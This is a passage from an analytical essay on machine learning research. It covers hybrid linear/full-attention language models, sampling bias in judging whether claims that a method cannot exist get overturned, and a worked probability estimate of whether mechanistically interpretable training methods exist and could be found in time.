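Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons in each attention head. *State-space models* and the closely related *linear attention* instead summarise the past in a table of fixed size. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the rule for Mamba-2, a well-known state-space design:

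H_t = a_t H_(t−1) + b_t u_tᵀ and r_t = H_tᵀ c_t

H_t is the summary after token t, and a_t sets how much of the previous summary remains. The model writes the new content u_t in the direction b_t, then reads the summary in the direction c_t. An earlier token i therefore contributes

(c_t · b_i) × a_(i+1) × … × a_t × u_i

to what the model reads. If every a is 0.99, a token 500 steps back retains only 0.7% of its original strength. Setting a to 1 stops the fading, but a summary with 128 separate directions can hold only 128 items without interference. After that, reading one item also picks up traces of others, as in superposition. Attention keeps every token separately, which takes more memory but makes exact retrieval easier.

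*Hybrid* models combine linear and full attention, often with three linear-attention layers, which need less compute, for each full-attention layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear-attention layers in these models determine what to retrieve and the full-attention layers retrieve it.

Tan and colleagues classified 58 published model releases by design. Hybrids made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026. These counts overstate the move away from attention, because they include models that mix different forms of attention as hybrids. Tan and colleagues also list the designs of 11 of the highest-scoring models with downloadable weights in September 2026. In five of these, most layers replace attention with a fixed-size summary. The five include Kimi K3, the largest of the 11, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

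All 11 models still have some way to retrieve individual earlier tokens. MiniMax released a hybrid with linear attention, went back to full attention, and later adopted a mix of dense and sparse attention. The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that a leading open model needs full attention in every layer, but not the claim that it needs some attention. The survey cannot show whether either claim holds for closed models whose makers do not publish their designs.

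A theoretical result also supports keeping some full attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) compares what linear-attention and full-attention layers can compute, and concludes that adding even exponentially more linear-attention layers brings only a marginal gain relative to full-attention layers.

### Differences from the overturned claims

| Goal | Effort | Evidence that it is possible | Theoretical obstacle | Achieved so far |
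|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and accurate image classifiers | More than 13,000 papers | Human vision, and well-separated classes | A proven conflict for some data | 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Training without backpropagation | Many small studies, few with large language models | Brains, if they learn without it | Random trials reveal little about billions of weights | Backpropagation confined to modules, up to 2 billion parameters |
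| Leading language models without attention | Heavy, with strong commercial demand | No direct evidence | A summary of fixed size loses detail | Attention in about one layer in four |

The amount of effort and demand does not distinguish these cases from the four that ended in success. Researchers have worked far more on adversarial robustness than on training deep networks without normalisation, which few people tried to do until shortly before they succeeded. All seven cases also had clear measures of success, although a robustness score is only as reliable as the attacks used to test it.

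The theoretical obstacles differ more. On-off units and badly chosen starting weights were obstacles that researchers could remove by choosing different ones. The obstacles in the table involve limited resources, such as memory or the information in each trial, and the partial successes mostly use less of the resource-intensive component instead of eliminating it. But this distinction is easier to draw in hindsight, because vanishing gradients could also have looked like an unavoidable consequence of depth before researchers found better starting weights and units.

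Superposition suggests a similar limit for interpretable networks. The partial successes are consistent with such a limit, because they make only one part of a network readable or explain small circuits using a lot of resources. This gives more reason to doubt the strong claim than the intermediate one. The failure to find a method is weaker evidence here than in adversarial robustness, where people have searched far more.

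### Whether the cases are a fair sample

Four reversals and three claims that wholly or partly stand do not imply that such claims fail about half the time, because reversals are easier to remember. The method that overturned a claim is still in use and reminds people of the reversal, whereas no such method exists for a claim that still stands. Suppose researchers have made 100 claims of this kind and later work has overturned 20. A writer who has heard of 80% of the overturned claims and 10% of the others can name 16 reversals and 8 claims that still stand, so two thirds of her examples are reversals even though only a fifth of the claims were overturned.

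She could correct for this by dividing the odds in her sample, 2 to 1, by 8, the ratio of the two chances of being remembered. That gives the true odds of 1 to 4. Nobody knows this ratio for real claims about machine learning. The claims that still stand are a biased selection too. Adversarial robustness and attention are famous because people still work on them, and a list of famous problems leaves out goals that people quietly gave up.

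The length of the wait matters as well. A single success can overturn a claim that no method exists, but without an impossibility proof, no amount of failure can confirm it. Suppose half of all missing methods exist, and researchers have a constant 5% annual rate of finding each one that does. The share of claims overturned after t years is

0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.05t))

The share of claims refuted is 20% after 10 years, 39% after 30 and 48% after 60. A study that stopped after 10 years would find that most claims had survived, even though half were false from the start.

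A fair sample would start with lists of wanted methods that researchers wrote before anyone knew the outcomes. Rosenblatt's 1962 open problems are one such list, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* could be another in future. Someone would have to follow every item, including abandoned ones, for the same length of time and record how much work went into each. If the true success rate were 30%, a random sample of 50 problems would estimate it with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 17 for a sample of seven.

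The lists would also need precise definitions of success. Jonathan Frankle, who worked on the lottery ticket hypothesis, has bet the computer scientist Sasha Rush that a "Transformer-like" model will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 (Manifold, *Is attention all you need?*). In November 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) put the probability of a similar outcome at 98%. But if the leading model has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, people could reasonably disagree about whether it is Transformer-like.

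No study of this kind is known for machine learning methods. The nearest equivalent is *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), in which Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette examined how long conjectures take to be proved. Their data were consistent with a conjecture having a constant 1% chance of being proved each year, or an average time to proof of 100 years. At that rate, a conjecture has a 16% chance of being proved within 17 years, the time between *Perceptrons* and the widely read papers on backpropagation.

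Hisano and Sornette warned that their list was incomplete and that growth in the number of mathematicians hid the true pattern. Mathematicians also tend to propose conjectures they already believe, whereas people may want a training method without much reason to think it exists. The figure of 1% a year is therefore a poor guide to how often missing training methods are found.

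## An estimate worked through with numbers

Nobody can measure how likely a training method is to exist, so every input to an estimate is an assumption. A reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

### The modest claim

The rule for failed searches does not apply if the search has succeeded, and for small networks it arguably has. Liu, Gan and Tegmark wrote down the formulas that some of their toy networks compute. Gao and colleagues used their account of a bracket-counting circuit to predict an error, and the full model made it. What remains uncertain is whether such results are sound and whether they count. Let s be the probability that at least one of them is a real case of understanding a small network trained for the purpose, and m the probability that a method exists even if none of them is. Then

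P(modest claim) = s + (1 − s)m

With s at 0.95 and m at 0.7, this gives 0.985. Even with m at zero it would be 0.95, so the general arguments about existence hardly matter here.

A stricter version of the modest claim requires people to understand every part of a small language model, and nobody has achieved that. In the best weight-sparse model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, only 15% of the nonzero weights had a reliable rule. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. The search has failed so far, so the usual rule applies. Small experiments need little computing and researchers have tried many, so suppose d, the chance that the search would have found an existing method, is 0.4. A starting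 probability of 0.9 that a method exists then falls to 0.84, and one of 0.8 falls to 0.71. The partial successes are a reason to raise these estimates somewhat.

### The strong claim

No known method gives mechanistic understanding of the most capable systems without major drawbacks, so the estimate should start from the failed search. It compares an optimist, a sceptic and a later optimist, who starts from the same p as the first optimist but makes the estimate after a far larger search has also failed.

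| Assessor | Starting probability p | Detection probability d | Probability after the failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Sceptic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Later optimist | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.29 |

The starting values come from three judgements, each assuming the previous one is true: that a highly capable network people can understand is possible, that some regulariser people could specify in advance leads training to it, and that the loss of efficiency is small. The optimist gives each a probability of 0.8, which multiplies to 0.51, because there are many different good models and no impossibility proof. The sceptic gives them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.21. His figure for efficiency is the lowest because superposition saves so many neurons. Their probabilities differ by at most 0.3 on any one judgement, but her starting value is more than twice his.

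The sceptic could also cite *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describes networks as having some legible structure that drives their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Researchers have made little progress in understanding the heuristics. If the heuristics are necessary for the best performance, a regulariser that removes them makes the network less capable.

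To estimate d, suppose the effort needed to find a method is between 100 and 10 million person-years, with each tenfold step equally likely. Researchers have spent very roughly 90 to 500 person-years on the search so far. At 125 person-years, they have covered a tenth of one of the five tenfold steps, which gives the optimist's d of 0.02. At 500, d is 0.14. The sceptic's 0.2 requires 1,000 person-years, which he might reach by counting unpublished failures. The later optimist's 0.6 requires 100,000, several hundred times the effort so far.

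### Adding neglect as evidence

If there is a 20% chance that researchers examined the idea properly, and the other earlier assumptions about neglect hold, we divide the odds that such a method exists by 1.10. This lowers the optimist's estimate from 0.49 to 0.47 and the sceptic's from 0.17 to 0.15. The later optimist should not make this adjustment, because after 100,000 person-years the idea is no longer neglected.

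The DeepMind team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks after years of work, but that probably doesn't justify a figure well above 20%, because most of the work it describes used sparse autoencoders on ordinary models. The team also wants its research to pay off within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five. People on that timetable can abandon an approach even if they think it would eventually work. A comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important scientific discoveries, which are hard to justify in advance.

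Gao describes another reason for neglect, unrelated to whether a method exists. Researchers who adopt a stricter test of interpretability get results that look no more impressive than earlier ones, so few want to write those papers.

### Which input matters most

Changing one of the optimist's inputs at a time shows how much each matters for the strong claim.

| Change to the optimist's inputs | Estimate, including neglect |
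|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| p falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.18 |
| d rises from 0.02 to 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Chance that researchers examined the idea rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.43 |

The starting probability affects the result far more than the other inputs. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.2 has the same effect as a failed search with a d of about 0.75, and no one could claim a d that high for the most capable systems today. Better records of who tried what would therefore do little to settle the disagreement between the optimist and the sceptic. Both would learn more from evidence about their three judgements, such as a measurement of whether the penalty for weight sparsity shrinks as models grow.

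### The intermediate claim

If a readable last layer counts as understanding, Steerling-8B probably establishes the intermediate claim already. If understanding has to be mechanistic, no method does.

All three judgements are easier to accept under the mechanistic standard than for the strong claim, so suppose the optimist starts at 0.7 and the sceptic at 0.4. Researchers have tested several designs on models with billions of parameters, but many of the failures share a cause and most families of methods remain untested at that size, so a d of 0.25 seems reasonable for both. The failed search then lowers the optimist's estimate to 0.64 and the sceptic's to 0.33.

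Methods that nearly succeed are some evidence that a successful one exists. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the researchers did not try to explain the neurons. Gao writes that his team's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining an existing one.

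Suppose progress like this is 1.5 times as likely if a method exists as if none does. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises the optimist's probability to 0.72 and the sceptic's to 0.43, and the adjustment for neglect lowers them to 0.70 and 0.41. The 1.5 is the least certain of these inputs. Someone who thinks the near misses are no evidence about useful language models would leave it out, which gives 0.61 and 0.31.

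### Finding a method in time

A method that researchers discover in 2080 is no help to people who have to decide in 2035 whether to trust an AI system. The probability that matters to them is a product:

P(useful in time) = P(exists) × P(found in time, if it exists) × P(cost is bearable, if found)

The second factor needs a deadline. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts, a research organisation, asked machine learning researchers in December 2024 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042, five years earlier than the date in the 2023 survey. That leaves 16 years. If the total effort on interpretable training keeps growing by 21% a year, it will grow 21-fold, or by 1.32 powers of ten. With d at 0.25, the search has covered a quarter of a five-power range, so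 3.75 powers remain, and the chance of finding a method by 2042, if one exists, is 1.32/3.75, or 0.35.

The intermediate claim allows costs that many developers would refuse to pay. If the method multiplies the total cost by a factor between 1 and 25, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and developers accept anything up to fivefold, the chance that the cost is bearable is 0.5. For the optimist, the product is

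0.70 × 0.35 × 0.5 ≈ 0.12

and for the sceptic it is 0.07. They are far apart on whether a method exists, yet both should expect to reach 2042 without one they can use.

The deadline changes the result more than anything else. With only five years left, the optimist's 0.12 falls to 0.04, though it would be 0.11 if AI systems let researchers do ten times as much work each year. The same survey asked when every occupation could be automated, and the 50% date was 2098. At the current rate of growth, the search would cover the whole range well before then, so the optimist's figure would rise to 0.35. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers could not fully explain the 56-year gap between the two answers.

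### What researchers expect

Few researchers have put numbers on these questions. The closest figures come from an October 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Only 20% of the 912 respondents gave better than even odds that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The median answer was "unlikely", meaning 10% to 40%. For 2043, the median answer was an even chance that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The 2043 question sets a lower bar, so 15 more years of research can't account for the whole difference. Both questions cover every route to a correct explanation, including post-hoc methods.

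Gao and Nanda stated their views within a few days of each other in December 2025. Gao is enthusiastic about fully understanding neural networks but concedes that it "might not even be possible". Nanda's team no longer prioritizes that aim but says it can't rule out success with enough time and investment. They also agree that present methods are too expensive. Gao's group considers weight-sparse models unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best systems, and Nanda's team sees "no signs" that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for such systems.

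They differ mainly on the chance of finding a method in time and at a bearable cost. Gao expects progress on small models to accumulate. He thinks that with better measures of interpretability, researchers could produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that studying it would teach them how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Someone who replied to him argued that a research programme should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda's team doubts long-term bets without clear milestones. Nanda had already told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he once saw a low chance that the field would be "an incredibly big deal" and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised Nanda's view of the most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

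In a comment on the post by Nanda's team, a researcher who had left interpretability out of an earlier list of open safety problems called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". That view implies a much lower p, although the researcher was criticizing the attempt to understand ordinary networks.

The companies that sell interpretability are more confident. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that people can build the tools for understandable frontier systems. Nearly all the uncertainty is then about whether they can do so before superintelligent models are in wide use. At Guide Labs, Madsen and colleagues conclude from Steerling-8B that a model can be both interpretable and competitive. By "interpretable" they mean that the model has a readable concept layer, so they define success differently from Gao and Nanda before anyone estimates a probability.

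### Common errors

People who make this estimate informally often count related attempts as independent. The earlier comparison with the three claims lists nine methods. If each had an independent 2% chance of meeting the strong claim, d would be 0.17, close to the sceptic's figure. If all nine depended on one idea with a 2% chance of being right, d would be only 0.02. The sceptic should therefore check that he did not reach 0.2 by treating related papers as independent.

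Another mistake is to change the definition of success midway. A critic of Gao's post described how the goal can shift from full human understanding to the ability to answer any particular question given enough time, and then to answers that are only more robust than those of less ambitious methods. Someone who takes p from the easiest goal and d from the hardest might combine 0.8 with 0.02 and conclude that an undiscovered method almost certainly exists. People make the opposite error when they apply the d of 0.4 for small networks to the strong claim, on which few methods have been tested.

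A method that fails at small scale may still work in large networks. The sparse models of Gao and colleagues improved with width, so a test on a narrow model alone would have made the method look worse than it is. Suppose that half of the methods that work in large networks fail in small ones. A failed small test then cuts the odds that a method works in large networks by half at most. A method that succeeds in a small test may also fail in a large network, because a method that gives tidy circuits for closing quotation marks may have no tidy way to represent medical knowledge.
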